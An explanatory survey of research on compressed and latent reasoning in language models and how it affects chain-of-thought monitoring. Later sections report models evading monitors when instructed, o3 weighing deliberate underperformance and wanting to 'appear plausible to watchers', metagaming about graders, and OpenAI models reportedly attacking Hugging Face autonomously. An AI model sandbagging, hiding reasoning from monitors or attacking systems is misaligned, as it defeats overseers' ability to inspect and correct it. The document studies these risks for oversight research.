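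Abstract Chain-of-Thought's traces are short because of training and the 128-symbol limit, not because its language is denser than words. Choosing among 64 symbols conveys at most 6 bits, while the limit for an ordinary token is about 17 bits, as calculated earlier for DeepSeek-V3's vocabulary.

Ramji and colleagues also compared Abstract Chain-of-Thought with stepwise internalization, which trains a model on written solutions while gradually removing the steps, without adding new symbols. With stepwise internalization, Qwen3-8B scored 88.6 percent on MATH-500 using 169 tokens. With Abstract Chain-of-Thought before reinforcement learning, it scored 88.0 percent using 173. On the two smaller models, Abstract Chain-of-Thought scored higher by two points or less. Most of the reduction in tokens was therefore possible without new symbols, though stepwise internalization needed many more rounds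 of training.

The symbols do contribute something, however. When Ramji and colleagues shuffled the symbols in each trace, accuracy fell from 90.6 to 82.8 percent, about the level of the original model. With identical pause tokens in place of the symbols, accuracy was only 78.6 percent. The gain therefore cannot come entirely from having more positions to compute at, which is how filler tokens can help.

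### A code made from pictures of text

*Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* builds its symbols more directly from human reasoning. Its method, Discrete Latent Reasoning, turns a written solution into an image and compresses it with an encoder designed for pictures of text, reducing the solution to between an eighth and a twentieth of its length in tokens. Clustering then replaces each piece of the compressed image with the closest of 10,000 standard patterns, and each pattern becomes a new symbol in the language model's vocabulary.

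The language model first learns how the symbols correspond to text, then learns to write them between a question and its answer, and finally improves through reinforcement learning. In that last stage, a separate decoder translates the symbols back into English, and the original model tries to answer the question using the translation. Part of the reward depends on whether that answer is right.

In two of the translated traces, the arithmetic survived better than the names and units. In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the task is to find his weekly total in metres. The decoded trace correctly calculates 3 × 60 = 180 and 180 × 3 = 540, but gives the distance in miles. Another translation assigns Eliza's wages to Ethan. Some of these errors may come from the decoder.

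With Qwen3-4B, the method scored 62.2 percent on school math problems with about 6.5 symbols per trace. That was more than twice the score for immediate answers but well below the 83.1 percent for written reasoning. The method did best on simple problems. On MultiArith, a set of basic arithmetic questions, it scored 97.8 percent with four symbols, compared with 98.5 percent for written reasoning with 58 tokens. On GSM-Hard, which puts large, awkward numbers into school math problems, it scored 19.3 percent, compared with 52.3 percent for written reasoning.

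*Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* also reports results on MATH-500 for three sizes of a related model, Qwen3-VL:

| Parameters | Immediate answer | Written steps | New symbols | New symbols with reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 20.8% | 29.2% | 29.4% | 34.0% |
| 4 billion | 29.4% | 55.8% | 35.4% | 44.6% |
| 8 billion | 33.5% | 69.4% | 39.8% | 54.0% |

The symbolic traces were about 30 tokens long and the written ones about 300. At 2 billion parameters, symbolic reasoning trained with reinforcement learning beat written reasoning by almost 5 points, but at 8 billion it was 15 points behind. This comparison gives the symbolic models an advantage, because the written-reasoning models had no reinforcement learning. When neither had it, the two were level at the smallest size, and written reasoning was 30 points ahead at the largest.

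The results still improve with model size, and the shortfall grows in points but not proportionally. At both 4 and 8 billion parameters, the full method provides nearly 60 percent of the improvement that written steps bring over an immediate answer. Models that are better at mathematics gain more from reasoning, so losing the same proportion of that gain means losing more points.

### Sampling a path through hidden states

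Latent Thought Flow returns to continuous hidden states but changes how the model learns to choose them. Zou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Thought Flow*, start from the idea that many different lines of reasoning can lead to the same answer. Their model produces a range of possible next states, samples one, and then either stops or continues. Each complete path τ receives a reward

R(τ) = V(τ) × exp(−λT)

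where V(τ) measures how good the resulting answer is, T is the number of hidden states in the path, and λ sets the penalty for length.

Ordinary reinforcement learning pushes a model towards the paths with the highest reward. Zou, Huang and colleagues instead train it to sample every path in proportion to its reward. If two paths lead to equally good answers, one in two steps and the other in four, and λ is 0.1, the model should take the shorter path about 1.2 times as often as the longer one, so it still uses both.

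Latent Thought Flow has the model stop at each point along a path and give an answer, whose quality helps to show how useful the path has been so far. This provides a training signal at every step and so addresses the weak signal at later steps that Chen and colleagues found when they checked only final answers. Written solutions, where available, also guide early training. In a comparison on a model with 1 billion parameters, Latent Thought Flow averaged 59.7 percent accuracy with two hidden states, while standard reinforcement learning averaged 47.5 percent with 12.

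On school problems, Llama 3.1 8B reportedly scored 53.1 percent when it reasoned in an average of 3.4 hidden states, compared with 19.2 percent when it reasoned in a written trace of 121 tokens.

That second figure is hard to believe. GPT-2, a far smaller model, scored 42.9 percent with written steps in Hao and colleagues' experiments on the same kind of problems, and Qwen3-4B scored 83.1. Zou, Huang and colleagues also report 24.2 percent for a version of Llama that answered with no intermediate steps, so writing out the steps apparently made the model worse. Their plain written traces average between 120 and 122 tokens on every test, while Qwen3-4B's range from 54 on easy problems to 189 on difficult ones. A length limit could explain both the low score and the uniform length, because a trace that stops partway often hasn't reached an answer.

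The comparison with other latent methods is more credible. On the same problems, Latent Thought Flow scored 3 points higher than the best of them and used slightly fewer hidden states. But this provides little evidence that reasoning works better in hidden states than in words.

Of the three methods from 2026, Abstract Chain-of-Thought was tested against the strongest written-reasoning baseline, though Ramji and colleagues turned off Qwen3's "thinking mode", the setting in which it writes its longest traces. The method roughly matched that baseline except on AIME, where its symbols can have contributed little to the result. None of the three methods has clearly outperformed well-tuned written reasoning on hard problems, and their main experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters.

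### Running the same layers again

Recurrent depth keeps the written trace but runs some of the network's layers repeatedly, so more reasoning can take place between written tokens. For example, if a 60-layer network runs its middle 20 layers three times, it does the equivalent of 100 layers of computation for each token it writes. Coconut replaces written reasoning tokens with hidden states. Without looping, the same network would go through 360 layers of computation over six hidden states before it wrote anything.

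Looped networks are also easier to train than Coconut. Training has to compute Coconut's hidden states one after another. In a looped network, each position starts from a known token, so training can run the first loop on a whole page at once, then the second loop, and so on. Developers can use looping from the start of pretraining, on the same human text other models learn from. This probably makes looping much more practical for a large model.

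Each loop also requires computation. Recurrent depth reduces total computation only if the model then writes fewer tokens, or if a smaller network with loops performs as well as a larger one without them.

### GPT-6 Astra

In early September 2026, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the technology publication The Information reported that part of the model used recurrent depth. The report drew a strong reaction because developers use traces to check what their models are doing. According to Kahn, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI appeared to have crossed a line that AI companies had otherwise respected, and that the industry has few such lines. At the AI Policy Network, a think tank, Peter Wildeford called the technique "potentially reckless" and pointed out that investigators had relied on traces to reconstruct a July incident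 in which several OpenAI models autonomously attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

Several of the experts Kahn contacted worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent. If recurrent depth became normal, other companies might use more of it, until models did all their reasoning out of sight. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was in an awkward position because he had helped write *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that this 2025 paper asked developers to measure and report how well they could monitor their models.

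Pachocki replied that OpenAI had worked to preserve readable reasoning since its first reasoning models. He expected monitoring to become harder, but "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". He also said that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, which roughly limits the effect of looping. *Compressed Chain of Thought* gives a rule of thumb by which doubling the depth would halve the extra tokens a task needs, so a long calculation would still leave a long trace.

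OpenAI's system card for Astra, which reports the company's own safety tests, nevertheless describes "a substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Astra scored significantly lower on monitorability than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, for traces and answers of most lengths.

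According to the system card, the evidence that Astra could evade monitoring came largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed it to do so. Overall, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security restrictions. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hid its reasoning in ordinary-looking text about something else, and took this to mean that the risk may mostly apply to tasks that need less reasoning. That would make sense if a model can do easy tasks without writing much but still has to write down its working for hard ones.

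OpenAI's published tests confirm the decrease in monitorability, while the details of Astra's architecture come from The Information's reporting. OpenAI's researchers objected to the alarm, but their reply that they had limited the use of looping implies that the model uses some. Pachocki left a fuller description for later, and neither the report nor the system card establishes that looping caused the decrease.

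### What lets a model write less

In November, OpenAI published a broader study of what makes models harder to monitor. The company measured how capable a model is when it has to answer without a chain of thought, as well as controllability, meaning how well a model can control what appears in its trace. Either ability could weaken monitoring, since a model might not need to write down its reasoning or might be able to leave out the revealing parts.

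According to draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, the company expressed capability without a reasoning trace as a time horizon. A time horizon is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, usually one half, where length is the time a skilled person would take. A ten-minute horizon without a trace would mean that the model could complete about half of ten-minute tasks with no written working.

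Four parts of a model's development made a difference:

- Models with lower perplexity after pretraining were better at reasoning without a trace. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. DeepSeek-V3's two and a half bits per token correspond to a perplexity of just under 6, which is like choosing among six equally likely options.
- Some changes of architecture also improved reasoning without a trace.
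- Reinforcement learning could make traces more controllable.
- Training on text generated by other models could do the same.

OpenAI calls both measurements imperfect proxies, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more intelligent. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has evidence of a similar trend from its own tests of unreleased models. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

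draganover collects evidence that models with lower perplexity are consistently better at reasoning without a written trace. Ordinary pretraining lowers perplexity, so it can make a model less dependent on written steps without a new architecture or new code. This supports Pachocki's remark that monitoring would get harder whatever happened to the architecture, although OpenAI's own study found that architecture can contribute.

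### The price of using words

Written traces contain more tokens than many problems require. Abstract Chain-of-Thought and stepwise internalization each removed about nine-tenths of the tokens on MATH-500 and lost only a few points of accuracy. Stepwise internalization did this without giving the model a better medium, so the inefficiency comes in large part from how much models write rather than from the limits of what words can express.

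Counting reasoning tokens per correct answer can exaggerate the advantage of replacing written steps. On MATH-500, the 8-billion-parameter version of Discrete Latent Reasoning used about 55 reasoning tokens per correct answer, compared with about 450 for written steps. A model that answers immediately would beat both by this measure because it uses no reasoning tokens, yet it gets only a third of the problems right. The saving is meaningful only where the methods are about equally accurate, which they usually weren't on difficult problems.

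Coconut's 20-point lead on ProsQA suggests that reasoning in words may lower accuracy on problems that involve a broad search, but that result comes from GPT-2 and a single type of artificial puzzle. On arithmetic, and on competition problems with the larger models, replacing words has mostly lowered accuracy or left it about the same.

None of these experiments involves gibberish. Coconut and Latent Thought Flow replace text with hidden states. The two symbolic methods use codes that researchers added to the vocabulary and taught to the model from written solutions. Astra runs its loops before it chooses a token, and that token can be an ordinary one.

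Two of the experiments come close to testing whether reward alone can produce a better language. When Ramji and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B the 64 blank symbols and went straight to reinforcement learning, it scored 82.0 percent on MATH-500, slightly below the 82.4 percent it had scored before training. When Discrete Latent Reasoning skipped the stage that teaches a model to write the symbols, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 21.4 percent on school problems, below the 26.2 percent for answering immediately. Both codes became useful only after the models had learned them from human reasoning. Reward might still produce a better code when a model repurposes existing words, because it has already learned what those words mean. But these failures suggest that such a code would be difficult to discover by trial and error.

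## Experiments that change the wording of the trace

A model can depart from ordinary English without new symbols by using its existing vocabulary differently. Researchers have asked models to reason in note form, equations or Korean, filled the space before the answer with dots, and trained models on working that belongs to a different problem. If English is a poor medium, at least one of these alternatives should get more answers right with the same number of tokens, or as many right with fewer.

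### Notes in place of sentences

The mildest change is to ask for brevity. *Chain of Draft* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) told models to think step by step but use at most five words per step, and showed them a few hand-written examples. In one problem, Jason has 20 lollipops, gives some away and is left with 12. An ordinary trace solves this in several sentences, while the draft is just "20 - x = 12; x = 20 - 12 = 8".

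OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 53.3 percent of the GSM8K school math problems when it answered immediately, 95.4 percent with ordinary traces of about 205 tokens, and 91.1 percent with drafts of 44 tokens. The drafts used about a fifth of the tokens and kept 90 percent of the accuracy gain from reasoning. On simpler tasks, such as tracking whether a coin is heads up after several people may have flipped it, drafts were as accurate as ordinary traces.

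Without the examples, drafts worked much less well. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 90.4 percent with ordinary traces to 65.5 percent with drafts, barely above the 61.9 percent it got with no reasoning. Small models lost a lot of accuracy even with examples. Llama 3.2 3B, for instance, dropped from 70.7 to 52.5 percent. Xu and colleagues suspect the cause is that models saw few such drafts in training, but they didn't test this by training a model on more of them. Small models may also need more forward passes. A lack of them can't fully explain Claude's drop, because with examples it wrote fewer tokens per problem (40 rather than 74) and still got 91.4 percent right.

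Lee, Che and Peng (2025), in *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?*, compared 31 instructions for shortening a trace. These are some of the results for GPT-4o on 500 university-level math questions (the last column is calculated from the other two):

| Instruction | Accuracy | Tokens | Tokens per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think step by step | 80.8% | 585 | 724 |
| Be concise | 80.4% | 415 | 516 |
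| Respond in Chinese | 75% | 326 | 435 |
| Abbreviate words as much as possible | 74.2% | 275 | 371 |
| Use no spaces or line breaks | 78.8% | 248 | 315 |
| Use only numbers or equations | 79.4% | 221 | 278 |
| Do not use proper grammar | 78.8% | 189 | 240 |
| Use only bullet points | 75.0% | 185 | 247 |
| Give only the final answer | 41.8% | 9 | 22 |

Dropping grammar cut the tokens per correct answer to a third, and the traces are still easy to read, including one that begins "lemme help u with this".

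Abbreviation used between 28 and 118 percent more tokens than ungrammatical English in all five models for which Lee and colleagues list both results, even though abbreviated text, such as "Slvng fr rdr f Z18", looks more compressed. This is probably because a model's vocabulary has a single token for most common words, while an unusual spelling has to be built from several tokens.

### Whether length or content matters

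Most of the 31 instructions gave nearly the same accuracy at a given trace length, and Lee and colleagues conclude that length matters far more than the form of the trace. They propose that each question has a "token complexity", a threshold such that the model answers correctly if its trace has at least that many tokens, and only then. On one competition problem, Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded with almost every instruction that led it to write more than about 53 tokens and failed with those that led it to write fewer.

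Across the models and tests, a single threshold per question correctly sorted about 90 to 97 percent of the results. Lee and colleagues chose each threshold to fit the same results it then sorted, which makes these percentages less impressive. A question that a model always gets right or always gets wrong also fits some threshold perfectly, whatever the reason.

An instruction that shortens a trace usually removes some of the reasoning too, so the curve mixes the effects of length and content. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) argues that content is what matters, and that a fair test has to change the length while keeping every fact, operation and intermediate value. Even then, a model may do badly with a rewritten trace because the style is unfamiliar. When researchers offered a model 335 wordier versions of traces, it rejected the first token every time as something it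 wouldn't have written, even when the same model had produced the rewrite under a different instruction.

Other experiments remove the words from the trace and keep the results. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) deleted everything except numbers and symbols, with little effect on accuracy. The paper compares the remaining tokens to variables in a program, which store values for later use. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) also put the lines in arbitrary order, and models still reached 83 percent accuracy. But these traces could include a statement of the answer, which was one of the parts the models needed. The models were also given the traces, and finding an answer in a jumbled trace is easier than working it out while writing one.

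Much of the English in a trace is therefore dispensable, at least in mathematics, but that doesn't mean models need another language. Lee and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o would reach its best accuracy on the university-level questions with an average of 121 tokens instead of 585 if it could write just enough for each question, and nothing for the ones it can't solve. All of that saving would come from matching the length to the question. In practice, no model can predict exactly how much it will need to write.

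### Reasoning in other human languages

English might also be a poor choice among human languages. *EfficientXLang* (Ahuja, Vaddamanu and Patra, 2025) asked three open reasoning models to reason through math problems in English and seven other languages, and to give the final answer in English. DeepSeek-R1 used more tokens in English than in any of the other seven, averaging 3,816, compared with 3,009 in Chinese, 2,677 in Spanish and 2,140 in Korean.

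Ahuja and colleagues conclude that reasoning in languages other than English can save 20 to 40 percent of the tokens without reducing accuracy. Their main measure counts a problem as solved if at least one of four attempts is right, which hides some of the losses. The results are more mixed when each attempt is scored separately. On MATH-500, DeepSeek-R1 was right 75 percent of the time in English and 74 percent in Korean, where it used 38 percent fewer tokens. On the much harder AIME 2025 exam, it used 48 percent fewer tokens in Korean, but its accuracy fell from 66 to 46 percent. Accuracy on that exam fell by at least six points in all seven languages, with the smallest drop in Russian.

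Another model, QwQ, wrote only 6 percent of its traces in Korean when tested in that language, so its apparent 90 percent saving in tokens is weak evidence for reasoning in Korean.

DeepSeek-R1's traces are shorter in other languages than in English, but not only because the words are denser. After GPT-4o translated those traces into English, they were still shorter than the ones DeepSeek-R1 had written in English. An example from Qwen3 suggests why. Asked to simplify √242, the model factored it as 2 × 121 in both Chinese and English and got 11√2. It stopped there in Chinese, but in English it also squared the result as a check, tried dividing by 11 first, and wrote that it could see no mistakes.

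Reasoning in another language therefore seems to change how much a model checks its work. That would explain why accuracy holds up on easy problems but falls on hard ones, where checking is more useful. A model could also skip these checks in English. In Lee and colleagues' comparison, GPT-4o used more tokens and made more mistakes in Chinese than in ungrammatical English.

The models in these tests were following an instruction, so the results give little evidence about models that mix languages without being told to, or about how much accuracy a model loses when developers train it to keep to one language.

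### Ciphers and rare notations

A substitution cipher keeps the content and structure of a text but changes what the reader sees. *ICL CIPHERS* (2025) replaced words in the tasks it gave to six models. In one version, each word had its own substitute, so a reader could in principle work out the original. In the other, the substitution couldn't be reversed. The models did better with the reversible version on all four datasets, so they were partly deciphering the text, and their hidden states showed signs of this. But the advantage was small, and these models only had to read the cipher. A model reasoning in a cipher also has to write it while working out each step correctly.

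*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Fang and Marks trained a model to reason in a cipher, then reconstructed its hidden reasoning from its intermediate layers.

Programming languages give a rough idea of how much familiarity matters. *EsoLang-Bench* reports that leading models solve 85 to 95 percent of standard programming tests, but only 0 to 11 percent of problems in esoteric languages, which have little training data. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt made no significant difference. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of familiarity, because esoteric languages are often deliberately awkward and would slow down even a fluent programmer.

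*Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?* compared models that reasoned in ordinary language with models that wrote code and then worked through it without running it. Across 40 algorithmic tasks, the results differed by only 0.15 percentage points. Running the code added 31.6 points over reasoning in ordinary language. Code is more precise and compact than English, so if ordinary language were limiting the models, we would expect working through code to help on these tasks.

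### Dots, counting and animal names

Replacing the trace with filler tokens removes its content altogether. The 2024 paper *Let's Think Dot by Dot* trained a small transformer to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero when each column is added separately and only the last digit of its sum counts. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three qualify, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both end in zero. With twelve three-digit numbers, the transformer got 66 percent right when it answered immediately, which is close to guessing, and 100 percent when a row of dots came before the answer. Each dot can add one pair of numbers, and the next layer can then look for a third that completes the sum. The pairs are independent, so the dots can do this in parallel.

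The transformer learned to use the dots only when half of its training examples had the sums for every pair written out. When it was trained on dots alone, it did no better than when it answered immediately. The same was true of nearly all the runs with worked examples in which each step depended on the one before. Commercial models of the time, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did not benefit from dots.

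Newer models do benefit from filler tokens, without any special training. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports that Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on fairly easy competition problems rose from 45 to 51 percent when a counting sequence came before its answer. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found larger effects on small systems of equations, such as "ab = 51, da = 2ab − 21, what is 3da − 79?" With filler, DeepSeek-V3's accuracy rose from 31 to 61 percent and Kimi K2's from 18 to 36 percent.

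Brauer and colleagues also took hidden states at the dots from intermediate layers and converted them into the tokens they most resembled. When the question was to add the atomic numbers of two elements, the first number appeared at the early dots, the second at later ones, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When DeepSeek-V3 got the sum wrong, both atomic numbers usually still appeared, but the correct sum was missing.

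To check that the model uses this information, Brauer and colleagues replaced the records stored at the dots for one system of equations with those from another. This changed the answer in 35 percent of cases, and in 6 percent the model gave the other system's answer. With the dots, the intermediate values appeared in the same order of layers as when the model answers immediately, but spread over more positions. In a written solution, by contrast, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. This fits the theory that dots only add parallel computation.

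The kind of filler also affects accuracy. In Brauer and colleagues' tests, dots, counting and the alphabet helped DeepSeek-V3 about equally, while scrambled sequences helped less, with a difference of about ten points on one task. Baherwani and colleagues tested 13 models with 17 kinds of filler, including lists of animals and Fibonacci numbers, and found gains of up to 13 points. Which filler worked best depended on the model, the task and the number of examples in the prompt. Some kinds lowered the accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B on multiplication from about 90 percent to almost zero, because the model produced rambling text instead of using the short answer format.

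Some of the gain from filler may be indirect. In one multiplication test, filler still helped when Baherwani and colleagues prevented it from receiving any information about the question, so that gain could not have come from extra work on the question. The filler may instead have changed how the model distributes its attention. Filler never matched ordinary written reasoning.

### Traces that belong to another problem

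A trace can also have the wrong meaning, rather than no meaning like the dots. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. They chose mazes because a program can check every step of a maze trace, which is nearly impossible for a trace in ordinary English.

The traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm. For each cell it reaches, A* adds the number of steps taken so far to an estimate of the number remaining, which is the horizontal plus the vertical distance to the goal. It then explores from the cell with the lowest total. If the search reaches column 7, row 4 in four steps and the goal is at column 10, row 6, at least five steps remain, so the trace contains the line "create 7 4 c4 c5". When A* explores from that cell, a matching "close" line is added. The path follows the trace.

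Valmeekam and colleagues prepared three versions of the training data. The first had only mazes and correct paths. The second added the correct trace (search record) for each maze. The third shuffled those traces so that each maze came with the trace of an unrelated one. Each model had about 380 million parameters and trained on 500,000 examples. They also ran a smaller test with Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model, using 50,000 examples and traces written as English sentences.

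The table gives the percentage of mazes solved. Every model was trained on mazes with no loops. The long-corridor mazes have few branches, and the caves have open chambers and loops.

| Model and training data | Same kind of maze | Long corridors | Caves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, paths only | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Small model, correct traces | 79.9 | 54.0 | 0.0 |
| Small model, swapped traces | 83.3 | 52.6 | 11.7 |
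| Qwen3-8B, paths only | 99.7 | 78.2 | 61.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, correct traces | 100.0 | 99.3 | 53.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, swapped traces | 98.0 | 76.6 | 38.1 |

The small model did as well when trained on traces swapped from other mazes as when trained on the correct ones, and far better than with no traces. The model trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace for the maze it was given. In a second pair of models, trained on mazes with randomly placed walls, the one trained on swapped traces scored 89.1 percent and the one trained on correct traces scored 56.2 percent. Mixing the two kinds of trace worked worse than using either alone, so Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that consistency matters more than correctness.

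Both pairs of models then underwent reinforcement learning, and accuracy rose in all four models. In the random-wall model with correct traces, accuracy rose from 56.2 to 89.1 percent, while the share of correct answers with a valid trace fell from 81.1 to 43.4 percent. Reward can therefore improve a model's answers while its traces become less meaningful.

The wrong trace may help more than the right one partly because correct traces are hard to write. About 36 percent of the traces from the first small model contained malformed text, compared with 10 percent for its counterpart trained on swapped traces, and models trained on correct traces often kept writing until they reached the length limit. Producing any plausible search record is easier. The answer is also a long list of moves written one at a time, so the model can do much of the sequential work while writing it.

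The finding that correct traces are useful held for the pretrained model Qwen3-8B, but the finding that swapped traces work just as well did not. Compared with training on paths alone, correct traces raised accuracy on long corridors by 21 points, while swapped traces gave almost no benefit and did much worse in caves. Valmeekam and colleagues describe the results as largely consistent with those of the small models, and point out that training on swapped traces greatly improved on the model without this training, which solved 1.3 percent. But training on paths alone is the fairer baseline. This is only one model, and it may have seen maze problems before.

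*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, which shares some researchers with *Beyond Semantics*, repeated the swap with artificial word problems whose answer is a single number. Its small models trained on swapped traces got 82 percent right overall. They solved nearly all problems with up to four operations but only 20 percent of those with fifteen, compared with 99 percent for a model trained on correct traces. On problems longer than any in training, they did about as well as always answering zero. Because the answer was a single number, the models could do the sequential work only in the trace, and they couldn't do it in a wrong one.

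The same paper also shuffled some of the tokens in correct traces. At 10 percent, the lightest setting, no trace passed the checker, but accuracy was as good as with clean traces, even on the longest problems. A formally invalid trace can therefore still contain the numbers the model needs. At 30 percent, accuracy on fifteen-operation problems fell to 75 percent.

### Why both meaningless and familiar tokens help

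*State over Tokens* (2025) proposes treating the tokens of a trace as carriers of a computation's state rather than as an English explanation of it. On this view, the words matter only through what later passes can recover from them. This accounts for most of the results. The dots themselves carry no state, so they can't replace a long calculation. Bare equations carry nearly all the state that a math problem needs. A trace from another problem carries the wrong state, but this does little harm if the question is easy or the model can work out the solution while writing the answer.

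The results also fit the idea that models initially reason better in forms that were common in pretraining. Claude 3.5 Sonnet needed examples before it could reason in drafts, and Qwen3-8B had to learn the new symbols of Ramji and colleagues from written solutions. English and programming code, both very common in training data, worked equally well. These results don't rule out that a model could learn a better notation with enough training, but clipped English already makes traces much shorter.

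Unreadable text can also appear without being useful. When Baherwani and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to Qwen3-235B, the model came to write some kinds of filler much more often than others. In later tests, the filler gave it no lasting benefit.

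## Unreadable traces observed in trained models

In the experiments described so far, researchers decided how a trace would depart from ordinary English, but some reasoning models have departed from it without being instructed to. Their traces contain anything from a stray Chinese word to long stretches of apparent nonsense, which is why people ask whether models are inventing a better language.

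### Mixed languages

DeepSeek described an early case in its January 2025 paper on R1-Zero and R1. R1-Zero's rewards did not depend on the wording of its traces, which switched between languages and were hard to read.

DeepSeek treated language mixing in reasoning traces as a fault. To make R1, it trained the model on readable worked solutions and added a language consistency reward to the reinforcement learning. The reward is the proportion of words in the trace that belong to the target language, according to the definition quoted in a comment under 1a3orn's typology of strange traces. If the target language is English, a 200-word trace containing ten Chinese words would score 0.95. The reward discourages mixing, but a trace full of misused English words could still earn the full reward.

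R1-Zero is useful evidence because DeepSeek published its rewards. With most other models, outsiders can only guess what training did to the wording.

A year later, language mixing increased sharply in one of OpenAI's coding models, GPT-5.3-Codex. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that 0.55 percent of the model's reasoning tokens were in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016 percent for GPT-5 and 0.012 percent for a version of GPT-5.2. A reader quotes these figures from OpenAI's system card in the discussion of *The unintelligibility is ours*, a 2026 essay by 1a3orn. The count excludes Spanish, German and anything else in the Latin alphabet, so the full amount of mixing may be higher.

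Apollo found that the foreign words often made sense in context, replacing an English word in an otherwise English sentence. They were also more frequent when the reasoning had degraded into repetitive loops. If the model switched languages because another language expressed the idea better, we would expect the switches to be most common when the reasoning was going well.

### The vocabulary of o3

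The strangest published traces come from o3, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2025. Ordinary users never see its raw traces, but Apollo read them while working with OpenAI on tests for scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. According to OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), Apollo had rate-limited access to the traces of o3 and the smaller o4-mini throughout the project. In September 2025 the two organisations published a paper with many excerpts, with Apollo's Bronson Schoen as lead author. Schoen has since become known for reading more raw traces than almost anyone else.

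Some of the excerpts are nearly normal. In one that 1a3orn reproduces, o3 considers doing badly on purpose and adds, "But we also want to appear plausible to watchers", evidently meaning people who might check its work. Other passages require some guesswork. A trace that OpenAI published later contains the phrase "They can inspect vantage of conversation", and describes a calculation as "parted of conversation", presumably meaning "part of". Some passages have no discoverable meaning, such as "But vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade."

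Schoen and colleagues measured how unusual the vocabulary was by comparing each word's frequency in the traces with its frequency in a large sample of web text. One of the most extreme results, cited in the discussion of *The unintelligibility is ours*, was that "overshadow" appeared up to 60,000 times as often in o3's traces as on the web.

A ratio like this depends heavily on how rare the word is in ordinary text. If it appears once in every ten million words, 60,000 times that rate is six in every thousand. At that rate, it would appear several times in a long trace, but most of the text would still be other words.

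The odd words were more common when o3 answered GPQA's graduate-level science questions than when it took the scheming tests, so the subject matter can't explain them. The scheming tests involve sabotage and surveillance, which might well prompt a model to write about illusions and watchers, but chemistry questions have no such themes.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist gave the same chemistry question to o3 and to DeepSeek's R1. R1 wrote fluent English. The trace from o3 began "Start with cyclohexanone ring overshadow parted" and went on to discuss which carbon atoms share a double bond, in the usual terms of organic chemistry. It continued with "But vantage illusions parted", followed by "Ok overshadow" and "Let's compute." The chemistry is in ordinary notation, and the odd words sit between the steps. If o3 had found a denser language for chemistry, we would expect the chemistry to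 be written in it. But this is only one trace, and the odd words could still serve a purpose, such as marking a change of approach.

The capitalised word "Myself" also appears often in the traces. Schoen suspects that it often means the part of the system that writes the trace, as distinct from "ChatGPT", which writes the answer. nostalgebraist initially had the same idea but became less sure, because "Myself" often seemed interchangeable with "I" or "we". In an excerpt published by OpenAI, "Myself (analysis channel)" supports Schoen's reading, but "Myself as ChatGPT", which appears soon afterwards, supports nostalgebraist's doubts.

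### Words that changed their use during training

The 2025 excerpts mostly show the finished model. In March 2026, Schoen and OpenAI's Jenny Nitishinskaya published a study on OpenAI's alignment blog about "metagaming", which is reasoning about how something outside a task's scenario will grade or monitor the model. They tracked the vocabulary through part of o3's training by comparing versions of the model saved at different points in its reinforcement learning on capabilities, before any safety training.

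They looked at four words, "reward", "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator", in five tests of deceptive behaviour, and sorted the uses by whether the word referred to something inside or outside the test's scenario. One of the tests is a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate. "Scoreboard" could mean the players' scores there, but in other contexts it could mean whatever is grading the model. Early in this stretch of training, the model rarely used the four words. As training continued, it used them more often, and a growing share of the uses referred to graders or overseers outside the scenario.

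This is the best public evidence of semantic drift in a commercial model, because it follows particular words over time. However, part of the change could be a change of subject. The model reasoned more and more about oversight over the same period, so it would have needed words for overseers more often. It also came to use "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for things that English speakers would usually call something else, and only this is drift in the strict sense. The five tests are also a small and somewhat arbitrary sample. OpenAI chose them for technical reasons and acknowledges that there is no principled reason to group them.

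Nothing in the study suggests that the new usage was more efficient. "Watchers" is no shorter than "graders". In a test that tempts the model to falsify a log, reasoning about oversight became steadily more common while the traces stayed about the same length.

A word like "scoreboard" is also harder for a researcher to catch than "overshadow", because it is an ordinary word in an almost ordinary sentence. A search for nonsense or for obvious terms such as "grader" would miss it. OpenAI found these uses only through extensive manual reading.

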